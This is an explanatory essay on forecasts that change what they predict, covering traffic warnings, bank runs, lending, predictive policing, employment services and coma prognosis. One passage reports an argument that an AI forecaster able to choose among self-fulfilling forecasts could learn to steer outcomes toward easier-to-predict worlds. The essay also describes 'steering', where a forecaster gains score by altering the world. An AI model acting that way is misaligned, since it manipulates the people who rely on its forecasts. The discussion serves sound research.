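# Accountability for AI forecasts that change what they predict

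## Forecasts that change what they predict

A performative forecast affects the outcome it predicts. Forecasts about people are often performative, unlike forecasts of rain. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual way to judge a forecaster is to compare the forecast with the outcome. If the forecast helped to produce or prevent the predicted outcome, that comparison can hide errors or make a sound forecast look wrong, and it becomes less clear who should answer for the result.

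The July 2011 closure of a Los Angeles freeway is a well-documented case, although the forecast came from officials, not an AI system. Demolishing half of a bridge over Interstate 405 required closing 10 miles of the freeway, which carries more than half a million vehicles on a typical summer weekend. Officials warned of gridlock across the region. The mayor predicted "an absolute nightmare", and a county supervisor coined the name "Carmageddon". Taylor and Wachs (2014), in *Carmageddon in Los Angeles*, compared traffic during the closure with the average of four ordinary summer weekend days and found that it fell far below normal. A drop was to be expected right beside the closure, where the freeway was cut off, but volumes also fell on the likely detours and on freeways more than 50 miles away. Most people who changed their plans cancelled trips. As the weekend went on and drivers saw open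 roads, they began to drive again.

Whether the forecast was wrong depends on what the officials meant. If they meant that the weekend would bring gridlock, it was wrong. If they meant that gridlock would come unless drivers stayed away, the weekend did not test the claim, because drivers stayed away. Testing it would require knowing the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened under a different forecast or action. In this case, that means what would have happened during the same closure without the warnings.

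A second closure of the same stretch, in 2012, comes fairly close to showing what would have happened without the strong warning. Officials toned down their messages, people gave up far fewer trips, and traffic rose on the streets beside the closure. On the Sunday, with the stretch still closed, Taylor and Wachs found virtually no deviation from normal traffic volumes, and they describe no jams like those the media had predicted in 2011, which were supposed to reach the Mexican border. So the original warning was probably exaggerated, even allowing for drivers' response to it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because drivers in 2012 had learned from 2011 and a count of vehicles doesn't measure delay.

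### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A performative forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true because of how people used it, and self-defeating if it fails because of how people used it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. Some hospitals use a model to estimate how likely a patient is to return soon after discharge. A high estimate triggers follow-up care, which keeps the patient well, and the forecast fails. Other models estimate the chance that a patient will die. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the forecast comes true.

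Neither label implies that a forecast is good or bad. The hospital wants its readmission forecasts to turn out wrong, and so do US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate in order to help them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the school districts as a running example. Many performative forecasts also fit neither label. For example, a higher interest rate may raise a borrower's chance of default from 10% to 15%, and the borrower may still repay.

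Suppose the patient whose treatment the doctors withdrew would have died a week later anyway. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, would still call the forecast self-fulfilling, since the decision based on it brought about the death. They compare this to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have started one. This seems right. Whether a forecast brought about an outcome is therefore a separate question from whether the outcome would have occurred without it, and an investigator may be able to answer only one of them.

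### The chain from forecast to outcome

Forecasts that change what they predict involve three parties. The forecaster is the person, firm or AI system that produces the forecast, the user is whoever acts on it, and the subjects are the people it is about. In consumer lending, these are usually a scoring firm, a lender and a borrower. The roles overlap on a motorway, where the drivers who use a traffic forecast are also among its subjects.

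A forecast changes an outcome only if someone treats it as credible, someone acts on it, and the action affects what was predicted. King and Mertens point out that the credibility need not rest on evidence. People rely on a forecast because the forecaster has a reputation, because others rely on it, because they like what it implies, or because it is the only one available. They may also rely on it because somebody designed the process that way, and this reason matters most for AI forecasts. When a lender's software reads a credit score and sets a rate, nobody weighs the score at that moment, because the lender decided to trust such scores when it built or bought the system.

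In a 1968 school experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils had done well on a test of intellectual "blooming" and would make remarkable gains within eight months. In fact, they had picked these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the pupils had gained significantly more on an IQ test than their classmates. Greater ability is unlikely to explain the difference, given the random selection. The teachers probably treated these pupils differently because of the forecast. Psychologists have argued ever since about how large such effects are.

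Surveys of drivers in eastern Japan suggest that many people who use traffic forecasts act on them. NEXCO East, which operates expressways there, publishes AI forecasts of the day's jams, using technology from the telephone company NTT Docomo. NEXCO East's *AI 渋滞予知 お客さまアンケート結果の概要* (2022) summarizes customer surveys on two roads, covering 854 regular drivers who had used the forecasts. Roughly 60% to 80% of them, depending on the road, reported acting to avoid the jam. People who answer a web survey about a service may be keener on it than most, and the surveys do not show that the jams got any shorter.

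The people a forecast is about can also act. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe loan applicants who change their payment patterns so that a model rates them as safer, and a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books in the home to predict student success.

### Changing the thing or changing its measurement

A forecast can affect an outcome in two ways that look identical in the data. For example, a teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may set harder work, so that the pupil learns more and earns a higher mark. Or she may teach as usual but mark the pupil's essays more generously. The forecast comes true either way, but only the harder work changes what the pupil knows. King and Mertens, who give this example, call the pupil's sensitivity to the forecast "substantive" and the marking's sensitivity to it "interpretive".

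The difference matters in policing, for example. If a model predicts a high crime rate in a district and the police send more officers there, the officers will record more of the crime that would have happened anyway. The measured rate rises while behaviour stays the same, and if those records then train the next model, the error can compound. But if someone measures crime independently of the patrols, and the extra officers drive offenders away, the same forecast, used in the same way, is self-defeating.

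How much the measurement can shift depends on how the forecaster words the prediction. "This pupil will succeed" leaves a good deal to the marker's judgment. "This pupil will answer at least forty of fifty multiple-choice questions correctly" leaves almost nothing to it, provided that nobody disputes the answer key. But precise wording doesn't stop a prediction from changing the pupil's actual performance, so the harder work could still make the second prediction come true.

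### How the idea developed

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, a claim later shown to be too strong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his argument: a forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. Morgenstern thought better statistics could not help, because the problem lay in forecasting social events at all. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that under a fairly mild condition there is always some forecast that remains true after publication.

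The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the belief true. The standard example is a run on a sound bank, in which depositors withdraw their money because they believe the bank will fail, and their withdrawals make it fail. The definition of a self-fulfilling forecast given above is broader because it does not require the forecast to start out false.

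Machine learning took up the problem late. Its standard theory assumes that deploying a model doesn't change the process that generates the data. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption and named the resulting field performative prediction. The adjective comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize," does something instead of describing something. Perdomo and colleagues' main tool is the distribution map, a function that assigns to each possible model the distribution of data that would follow its deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that Morgenstern, in the older economics, had in mind one central forecast about a whole economy, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate forecast for each person, and the effects add up.

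Tanimoto, Takeuchi and Kashima have since brought the idea back to road traffic. *Forecast as Intervention* treats the release of a congestion forecast as an intervention on drivers and includes the drivers' response in the model, which made the forecasts more accurate in their experiments.

### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

Many AI forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome cannot refute a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who gives a jam a 30% chance has not failed if the jam occurs. One has to look at many forecasts together. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 30% happen 30% of the time. The Brier score grades each forecast separately. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

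(*p* − *y*)²

One then averages over all the forecasts. A lower score is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who knows nothing and always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Imagine a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of a jam on each of ten Sundays. Suppose that nobody sees the forecasts, and that jams form on eight of the ten. Calibration is exact. Each Sunday with a jam costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each Sunday without one costs (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. (A forecaster who could tell the Sundays apart, and gave 100% to those eight and 0% to the other two, would also be calibrated and would score 0. Calibration alone is not a high bar.)

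Now suppose that the forecaster publishes the same ten forecasts, enough drivers go home early, and jams form on only two Sundays. Events given an 80% chance now happen 20% of the time, and the Brier score is (2 × 0.04 + 8 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.52, about twice the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The forecaster understands the road as well as before. The score is worse only because drivers acted on the forecasts and prevented six jams.

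Simpler measures have the same weakness. When NEXCO East (2018) tested another AI model, which predicts holiday jams months ahead, it counted every predicted jam that did not occur as an error. At most about a fifth of the predicted jams were errors of this kind. Under that rule, the forecast is marked wrong even if drivers prevented the jam by heeding a published warning. Yet NEXCO East has also said that its jam forecasts are meant to reduce jams by persuading people to avoid the crowded days and routes.

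### Accountability is not accuracy

Accountability means having to explain and justify a forecast or its use, and to face consequences if the justification fails. Accuracy can be part of a justification, but it is neither necessary nor enough. The forecaster who scored 0.52 might fully justify the forecasts by showing that drivers avoided the jams. A lender whose model correctly predicted how often borrowers would default may still owe them an explanation if the rates it charged caused some of the defaults.

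Such explanations are hard to get. King and Mertens imagine asking the forecaster to justify having brought about the outcome. The forecaster can reply that she was only predicting, and the user can reply that she was only acting on what she had reason to expect. Both may be sincere, because each treats the outcome as something that would happen whatever she did. An accuracy record will not settle the matter, since it doesn't show what would have happened otherwise.

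### Where software acts on AI forecasts

In some industries, users leave much of the work of acting on forecasts to software. Lending has gone furthest. Upstart, a US company that supplies AI models to banks and credit unions, says that more than 91% of its loans go through with no human involvement on its side, although each lender controls its own credit policy. In retail, the discount chain Dollar General uses an AI supply-chain platform to manage ordering schedules and lead times (Stroh, 2026, *Dollar General deploys AI across distribution centers, stores*). Macy's is extending an AI forecast for restocking from a pilot to wider use, according to a September report, though staff may still be involved in placing orders (Stroh, 2026, *Macy's rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool*). Google Maps predicts traffic from its users' live data and governments' historical records (Wang, 2026,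 *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*). A driver who follows a suggested route may be acting on a forecast without having seen it.

Performative forecasts are routine in at least four fields. A shop orders stock according to the demand it expects, and it cannot sell an item it did not order. Lenders use credit scores to decide who gets a loan and at what rate, and both decisions affect who defaults. Central banks publish forecasts of inflation and growth, and firms, households and the banks' own committees may act on them in ways that change inflation and growth. A recommender system, such as one that picks videos on a platform, predicts what a visitor will click on and displays it prominently, which makes the click more likely.

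## What counts as a correct forecast

A forecast of rain is correct if it matches the weather. When a forecast can affect the outcome, people use at least four standards of correctness, and a forecast can meet one and fail another. Under the outcome standard, a forecast is correct if it matches what happens after its release. Under the no-forecast standard, it is correct if it matches what would have happened if nobody had issued it. Under the conditional standard, the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each action the user might take, and each has to be right. Under the results standard, a forecast is correct if it leads to a good result.

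### Matching the outcome

For probabilities, the outcome standard needs a definition that allows for the forecast's own effect. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast *F* correct if

*F* = P(*Y* | do(*F*)).

Here *Y* is the outcome, and the right-hand side is its probability when someone sets the forecast to *F*. The "do" means that the forecast is set, not just observed. Jams may be common on days with high forecasts partly because the forecaster knew about a football match, and an ordinary conditional probability would mix that knowledge with the forecast's effect on drivers. With "do", only the published number varies, while the match and the rest of the day stay the same. A forecast that satisfies the equation, called a fixed-point forecast, equals the probability of the outcome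 once the forecast has been made and acted on.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Simon proved that some forecast equals the probability that results from publishing it, assuming only that the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short version of the argument. If R(*F*) is the probability that results from publishing *F*, the gap R(*F*) − *F* cannot be negative at *F* = 0 or positive at *F* = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If R is also continuous, the gap must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast equals the probability it produces. Forecasts over more than two outcomes require Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but the idea is the same.

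In the Sunday jams example, jams formed on 80% of Sundays when nobody saw the forecasts, and a published forecast of 80% cut that to 20%. If the effect is proportional to the forecast, then R(*F*) = 0.8 − 0.75*F*, and the fixed point is 0.8 / 1.75, or about 46%. If the forecaster publishes 46% every Sunday, jams form on about 46% of Sundays. She can find this number without knowing the formula. She publishes 80% for a while and sees jams on 20% of Sundays, then publishes 20% and sees jams on 65%, and each revision is a little closer to 46%. Firms that keep retraining a model on fresh data do something similar. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions under which retraining converges. One condition is that the data must not depend too strongly on the model.

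Continuity matters because without it the gap can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. A crowd of drivers with different tolerances for traffic probably responds fairly smoothly, but a single official with a cutoff does not, and neither does software that approves every applicant above a certain score. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, for example, that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold.

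Economists have disagreed about how widely the existence result applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that for most self-defeating public predictions a correct prediction exists, at least conceptually.

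### Three correct forecasts for one bank

Nothing in the existence argument limits the number of fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the chance of a run depends on the published probability *p*:

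R(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so publishing any of these forecasts produces a chance of a run equal to the forecast. Other forecasts don't match the chance they produce. For example, publishing 30% gives a chance of about 25%, and publishing 75% gives about 77%. If the newspaper kept revising its forecast to match the resulting chance, the forecast would move towards 10% from any starting point below 60%, and towards 90% from any starting point above 60%. It would stay at 60% only if it was exactly 60% to begin with.

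All three forecasts are correct by the outcome standard, but they have very different effects. The bank will probably survive after a forecast of 10% and probably fail after a forecast of 90%. Over many such banks, both of these forecasts would be calibrated and would average a Brier score of 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

There can be only one fixed point if a one-point change in the forecast always changes the resulting probability by less than one point. The Sunday forecasts meet this condition, but the bank forecasts do not, because when the forecast is near 60%, raising it by one point raises the chance of a run by about 1.2 points.

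Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast a fixed point when the published number equals the probability the forecaster herself would assign to the event after publishing it. Such a forecast is honest, though she may still misjudge how readers will react. They treat fixed points as the standard of honesty because readers could conclude nothing useful from published numbers if those numbers could be far from the real chances. They add that one might also care about which fixed point is chosen, since some are better than others.

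Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that an AI system allowed to choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts has discretion over what happens, and that training could lead it to use that discretion, for instance to bring about worlds that are easier to predict. Heitzig proposes that the system instead report a range of probabilities set by a rule fixed in advance. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from the probability of the event with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated revision of the forecast would reach. If the bank had a 30% chance of a run with no forecast, the system would report 10% to 30%.

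This removes the choice, but the answer can depend heavily on the estimated no-forecast chance. An estimate of 59% would give a range of 10% to 59%, while an estimate of 61% would give 61% to 90%. A variant that includes every fixed point avoids this sensitivity, but here its range would run from 10% to 90%, and depositors would learn very little from it.

### When no forecast is correct

Boeken and colleagues give a simplified pandemic example in which a government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the real chance 0%, and any forecast of 50% or less makes it 100%, so no forecast can equal the chance it produces.

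A real government would respond less mechanically. If its decision also depended on things the forecaster couldn't see, its response to the forecast would be steep but continuous, and a fixed point would exist somewhere around 50%. But a forecast at that point would be correct only because it left the government as likely to act as not, which few people would want from an epidemic forecast. Some Covid-19 forecasters avoided the problem by forecasting only a short way ahead, so that new public-health measures would have little time to change the numbers.

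Perdomo's result seems to contradict the lockdown example. He proved that a forecaster who may choose forecasts partly at random can always achieve calibration, however the outcome responds to the forecast, even if that response jumps. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how the outcome will respond, and can achieve calibration within many subgroups at once.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains how calibration can come from correcting past errors, without foresight. Its simplest forecaster starts at 0% and then predicts whatever happened last time. The list of forecasts is the list of outcomes shifted by one place, so after 100 rounds the average forecast and the frequency of the event differ by at most one percentage point. Applied to the lockdown case, with one forecast per season, this method first forecasts 0%, so the government does not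 lock down and an outbreak follows. The second forecast is 100%, so the government locks down and there is no outbreak. The third is 0% again. Every forecast is as wrong as it can be, yet the average forecast is 50% and outbreaks occur in 50% of seasons.

Agreement between overall averages is a very weak form of calibration. A stricter check groups similar forecasts and compares each group with its outcomes. The forecaster can pass this too, by choosing at random between 50% and 50.1% each season. In the lockdown example, an outbreak always follows a forecast of 50% and never follows one of 50.1%. An outbreak therefore follows about half of the forecasts when they are grouped as "about 50%", but both numbers are badly wrong when checked separately. Perdomo's guarantee is for checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, so it is consistent with this example, where no single number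 is right about the season that follows it but a mixture of numbers can be right on average.

Perdomo also shows that such calibration may be worth little. In his example, the chance of the event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50% and one percentage point below it for higher ones. There is again no fixed point, and a forecaster can again pass the checks by mixing 50% with a number just above it. The event then happens about half the time, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their Brier score is 0.25, about the worst that any forecast could get in this setting. A forecaster who always published 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time and would score 0.01. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", because the score improves when the forecast changes the world, though the forecaster has learned nothing new about it.

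*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) also distinguishes calibration within subgroups from giving the user a set of possible outcomes that rules some out and still contains the true one as often as promised. Calibration within subgroups means that the probabilities are right on average in each group, which doesn't provide such a set.

### What would have happened without the forecast

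For a warning like the one about the Los Angeles freeway, the natural comparison is what would have happened if nobody had heard it. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. Under the no-forecast standard, a public forecast is correct if it would have been right as a private one. This standard usually gives one correct forecast, even where the outcome standard gives three or none. If the government in the pandemic example would do nothing without a forecast, the correct forecast is 100%.

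Heitzig objects that a forecast made on the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" describes a situation its reader is not in, because anyone who reads it knows the premise is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the forecast no longer applies to her. This is a good objection to using the forecast as a guide to what will happen next, but it has less force against using it as a baseline for deciding whether a warning was justified.

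In practice, "without the forecast" can mean several things. A lender without a credit score might rely on a loan officer's judgment, buy a score from another firm or turn the applicant away. These choices lead to different chances of default, so someone has to specify what the user would have done instead.

A forecast can meet the standard and still mislead. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a case, based on a study from Pittsburgh, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care. The forecast was accurate about what would happen if doctors carried on as usual, as they would have without it. But it was meant to help doctors decide whom to admit, and a doctor who took "low risk" as a reason to send an asthmatic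 home would put the patient in danger.

The outcome standard does no better here. If the forecaster rates asthmatics as low risk, doctors send them home and too many die for the forecast to be accurate. If she rates them as high risk, doctors treat them intensively and most survive. Zezulka and Genin observe that she could be accurate only by rating asthmatics as medium risk and hoping that this confuses doctors into giving them a medium level of care.

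### A separate forecast for each action

In both the pneumonia and the lockdown examples, a single number influences the user's decision and must also correctly predict what follows that decision. A conditional forecast separates these two roles by giving one forecast for each action that might be taken. Climate scientists already do this when they project temperatures under several scenarios for future pollution. In the lockdown example, the conditional forecast is a 100% chance of an outbreak without a lockdown and 0% with one. The government chooses the lower risk by locking down, no outbreak occurs, and the forecast is correct.

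Boeken and colleagues call the target forecast-invariant if, once the action is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome:

P(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = P(*Y* | *A*),

where *A* is the action. There is then exactly one correct conditional forecast, and the forecaster doesn't have to anticipate how the user will react to it.

Knowing the action makes the forecast irrelevant to the outcome if two conditions hold. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and nothing else may influence both the action and the outcome. In the lockdown example, the first condition fails if citizens who hear an alarming forecast stay at home of their own accord. The forecaster would then have to condition on what citizens do as well as on what the government does. The second condition fails if a doctor admits patients either because their forecast risk is high or because they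 look ill. Admitted patients with a low forecast must have looked ill, so they may do worse than admitted patients with a high one, and the forecast may therefore still be related to the outcome among admitted patients.

Boeken and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary to guarantee that a correct forecast exists when the forecaster knows only which factors affect which, and not how strongly. If either condition fails, some response to the forecast would fit what is known but make every possible forecast wrong. A correct forecast may still exist in a particular case.

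Conditional forecasts are of limited help in the bank run example. The newspaper could publish one forecast that assumes the central bank guarantees deposits and another that assumes it doesn't. But without a guarantee, depositors would still react to the published number, and all three fixed points could return. Conditioning on the withdrawals would remove the fixed points, but the forecast would then take as given what it is meant to predict.

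Users also take only one action at a time, so most of a conditional forecast usually goes unchecked. Boeken and colleagues distinguish observational correctness, which concerns actions the user might take after seeing the forecast, from counterfactual correctness, which concerns actions she will certainly not take. Suppose one epidemiologist gives a 100% chance of an outbreak without a lockdown and another gives 60%, while both give 0% with one. The government locks down whichever forecast it receives, no outbreak follows, and both epidemiologists have a perfect record. Yet they disagree about whether the lockdown was necessary or merely prudent, which may be what the public most wants to know. The unchecked part of the forecast can also be the part that determined the decision. If a forecaster wrongly predicts a jam on Route A, every driver takes Route B and nobody discovers the error. Some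 scoring rules reward such a misreport.

### Forecasts for allocating help

Zezulka and Genin argue for a version of the conditional standard wherever public bodies use forecasts to allocate something valuable, such as hospital beds or job training. Their main example, based on a recent case in Austria, is an employment service that forecasts which newly unemployed people will still be out of work much later. Caseworkers use the forecasts to decide who gets training. A forecast of "high risk" could mean that the worker will stay unemployed unless the service helps, which is a reason to offer her training, or that she will stay unemployed whatever it does, which is a reason not to.

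The ambiguity comes from what the model estimates. Let *Y*¹ be the outcome with training and *Y*⁰ the outcome without it, and let *D* be 1 if the worker gets training and 0 if she doesn't. An ordinary forecast estimates the actual outcome,

*Y* = *D* × *Y*¹ + (1 − *D*) × *Y*⁰,

so it includes a guess about what the caseworker will do. Zezulka and Genin want the forecaster to report both *Y*¹ and *Y*⁰.

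Some invented numbers show the difference. Anna has a 70% chance of long-term unemployment without training and 65% with it. Ben has a 50% chance without training and 20% with it. If the service has usually trained people like Ben and not people like Anna, an ordinary model will put her at about 70% and him at about 20%. A caseworker who gives the last place to the person at higher risk will choose Anna. Her chance then falls by five points, while Ben's rises to 50%, because the model's forecast assumed he would be trained. A caseworker with all four numbers can see that training would help Ben much more, and that Anna probably needs some other kind of help.

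Zezulka and Genin also value such forecasts because people who disagree about goals can use the same numbers. In their example, some policymakers want to reserve places for workers at moderate risk, where they think the money does most good, and others want to help those at highest risk. Their earlier work on Swiss administrative data suggests that this dispute may rest on a factual mistake, which forecasts of actual outcomes could not have revealed. High-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most from them. Giving those workers priority would have narrowed the gap between men's and women's prospects without raising average long-term unemployment.

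The proposal works only if reporting the two numbers does not change them. They could change if doctors become complacent after hearing that a patient will do well in hospital, or if the patient overhears a grim forecast and responds less well to treatment. Zezulka and Genin think such effects will usually be small if the people who make the decision do not also give the treatment, and if they handle the forecasts carefully.

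Estimation is the harder problem. No worker is both trained and untrained, so her missing outcome has to be estimated from similar workers. If caseworkers chose whom to train for reasons that the records don't show, the estimate may be badly off. It is even less reliable for a kind of help that nobody has tried. For this reason, other philosophers have argued for staying with ordinary forecasts. Zezulka and Genin accept that ordinary forecasts are sometimes enough, but leave open how often. Still, an uncertain estimate of the right quantity seems a better basis for allocating help than a precise estimate that rests on an unstated assumption that the help has already been allocated.

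### Judging a forecast by its results

If a forecast can change the world, its effects might seem to be part of what makes it good or bad. The newspaper that covers the bank has three forecasts that meet the outcome standard, and it seems reasonable for it to choose the one that lets the bank survive. Moore's Law is a real example of a useful self-fulfilling forecast. It began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target around which the whole industry planned. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it left the curve. The forecast was valuable because it helped cause its own success.

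But under a results standard, a false forecast can also count as more correct than an honest one. If the newspaper publishes 0%, the formula gives an 8% chance of a run, slightly lower than the 10% chance after the honest forecast.

Zezulka and Genin explain why such forecasts may stop working. They imagine that caseworkers in Graz reserve training for people at moderate risk, and that the modellers, who want to help unemployed women, start rating more of them as moderate risk. This works at first, but then the caseworkers notice that the ratings have shifted, suspect that the model understates risk, and begin to reserve places for people it rates as low risk, who are more often men. The modellers lose the caseworkers' trust and make the original problem worse.

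The results standard also requires agreement on what a good result is. Agreement may be easy when hospital staff want to save lives and know how. In the employment service, people disagree about what a good result is, and a forecast with one side's values built into it can't help settle the dispute. The other side can't even use it to see what would be lost in a compromise.

Results therefore seem a poor test of whether a forecast is correct, though they are a legitimate basis for choosing between forecasts that are correct by some other standard. A newspaper that publishes 10% rather than 90% has misinformed nobody and can defend its choice openly. If it published 0%, it would have to rely on its readers not finding out.

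### The Sunday jams by all four standards

Applying the conditional standard to the Sunday forecasts requires knowing what drivers do. Suppose the share who go home early is a quarter of the published forecast, so 20% leave early when the forecast is 80%. Suppose also that each 1% of drivers who leave early lowers the chance of a jam by three percentage points. The chance of a jam then responds to the forecast as before, and a different forecast is correct under each standard.

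| Standard | Forecast that meets it | Sundays with a jam |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 46% | 46% |
| No-forecast | 80% | 20% |
| Conditional | 80% if nobody leaves early, and three points less for each 1% who do | Depends on how many leave |
| Results, counting only jams | 100% | 5% |

The forecaster who published 80% misses the outcome standard by 60 points and meets the no-forecast standard exactly. Her forecast is incomplete by the conditional standard because she gave the right figure for Sundays when nobody goes home early, but no figure for Sundays like these, when some drivers did. Whether the result was good depends on how much those drivers minded losing part of their day. If avoiding jams is all that matters, she should have published 100%, at least until drivers noticed that the jam she called certain happened on only one Sunday in twenty.

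## Errors that an accuracy record does not show

When predictions keep failing, the forecaster and the people who use the predictions have a reason to look for the fault. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling forecasts remove this reason, because the outcome matches the forecast even when there was a mistake in how it was made or used, so nobody is surprised or investigates. They call such mistakes "errors without error signals".

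In one thought experiment, three police captains receive daily predictions of crime hotspots. A software bug has made the predictions essentially random, but nobody knows this. The first captain sends extra patrols to the hotspots. The second uses the predictions only to share out the hard patrols fairly, and doesn't change how many officers each area gets. The third keeps her officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress. After a month, the second and third captains can see that the recorded crime doesn't match the predictions. The first finds more recorded crime in the hotspots than elsewhere, because more of her officers were there to record it. She has no complaint, and will probably trust the system more next month.

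The first captain could have found the fault by checking a figure that depends less on patrols, such as burglaries that residents phone in, but she would have needed a reason to check. King and Mertens add that organisations often adopt machine-learning forecasts without knowing why they work, which leaves the accuracy record as the main safeguard.

### Patrols and the crime they find

The captain's arrest records may also go back into the model that produced the hotspots. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied this feedback in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, using a simplified city with two districts and one officer.

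In one model, an urn of coloured balls represents the system's estimates of crime in two districts, with red for district A and black for district B. Each morning the system draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the system returns the ball and adds another of the same colour. Otherwise, it only returns the ball. The system adds no ball for the other district, because no officer was there to find crime.

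If the two districts have the same crime rate, the mix of colours settles at a level that depends on the starting mix and on luck, so it does not reveal that the rates are equal. A small difference in crime rates leads to a larger error. If a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance, B should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets practically all of them. Visits to B produce slightly more records, which lead to more visits and still more records. The true crime rates never change in this model, yet almost all recorded crime ends up in B because that is where the system sends the officer.

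Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Of two districts with many past incidents, the one with more drug use should have received 57% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not remove it.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how often officers visit each district. If officers spend 90% of days in A and the rest in B, the system discards 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. If both districts have a 10% crime rate, officers find about nine crimes in A and one in B over 100 days, and the system keeps an average of 0.9 from each. In simulations, this brought the urn and PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles police used, to roughly the right shares.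 But the correction assumes that visiting officers find crime at the true local rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail where they don't.

### Deaths that might have come anyway

A police force can always check its forecast by sending someone to the neglected district, but doctors who forecast the outcome of a coma often have no such check. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented patient, Hans, who is 62 and remains in a coma after doctors restart his heart. Tests suggest severe brain damage. His doctors and family decide to withdraw life support, and he dies.

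The forecast was self-fulfilling whether or not it changed the result. Mertens and colleagues call it transformative if Hans would have recovered with more treatment, and operative if he would have died or stayed severely impaired anyway.

Hospital records can't distinguish a correct forecast of death from a wrong one that led doctors to withdraw life support, because both appear as a poor forecast followed by a death. If doctors withdraw life support from 100 patients after a bad test result, all 100 will die whether the test is perfect, wrong about ten of them, or no better than a coin toss. These deaths therefore don't show how often the test is wrong. The opposite error is easy to see, because a patient who was expected to recover but never does remains in the care of the staff who made the forecast. Mertens and colleagues worry that doctors will become more pessimistic, because only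 their overly hopeful forecasts are shown to be wrong.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often pessimistic forecasts are wrong. In the study, 38 specialists reviewed 1,431 deaths from one hospital registry. Most of the patients had died after doctors withdrew life support, and the rest from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The specialists estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. The median estimate was below 1%, but at least one reviewer put the chance at 1% or more in 64% of cases, and at 10% or more in 14%. The reviewers often disagreed, and their expertise came partly from records that also don't show what would have happened if life support had continued.

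Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, came closer to a direct check. They followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Single tests had been wrong about some of these 33. Of the 29 in this group whose eye reflexes were checked in the first week, five had shown none, which is normally a bad sign. But no patient with two or more bad signs in the first two weeks had a good outcome.

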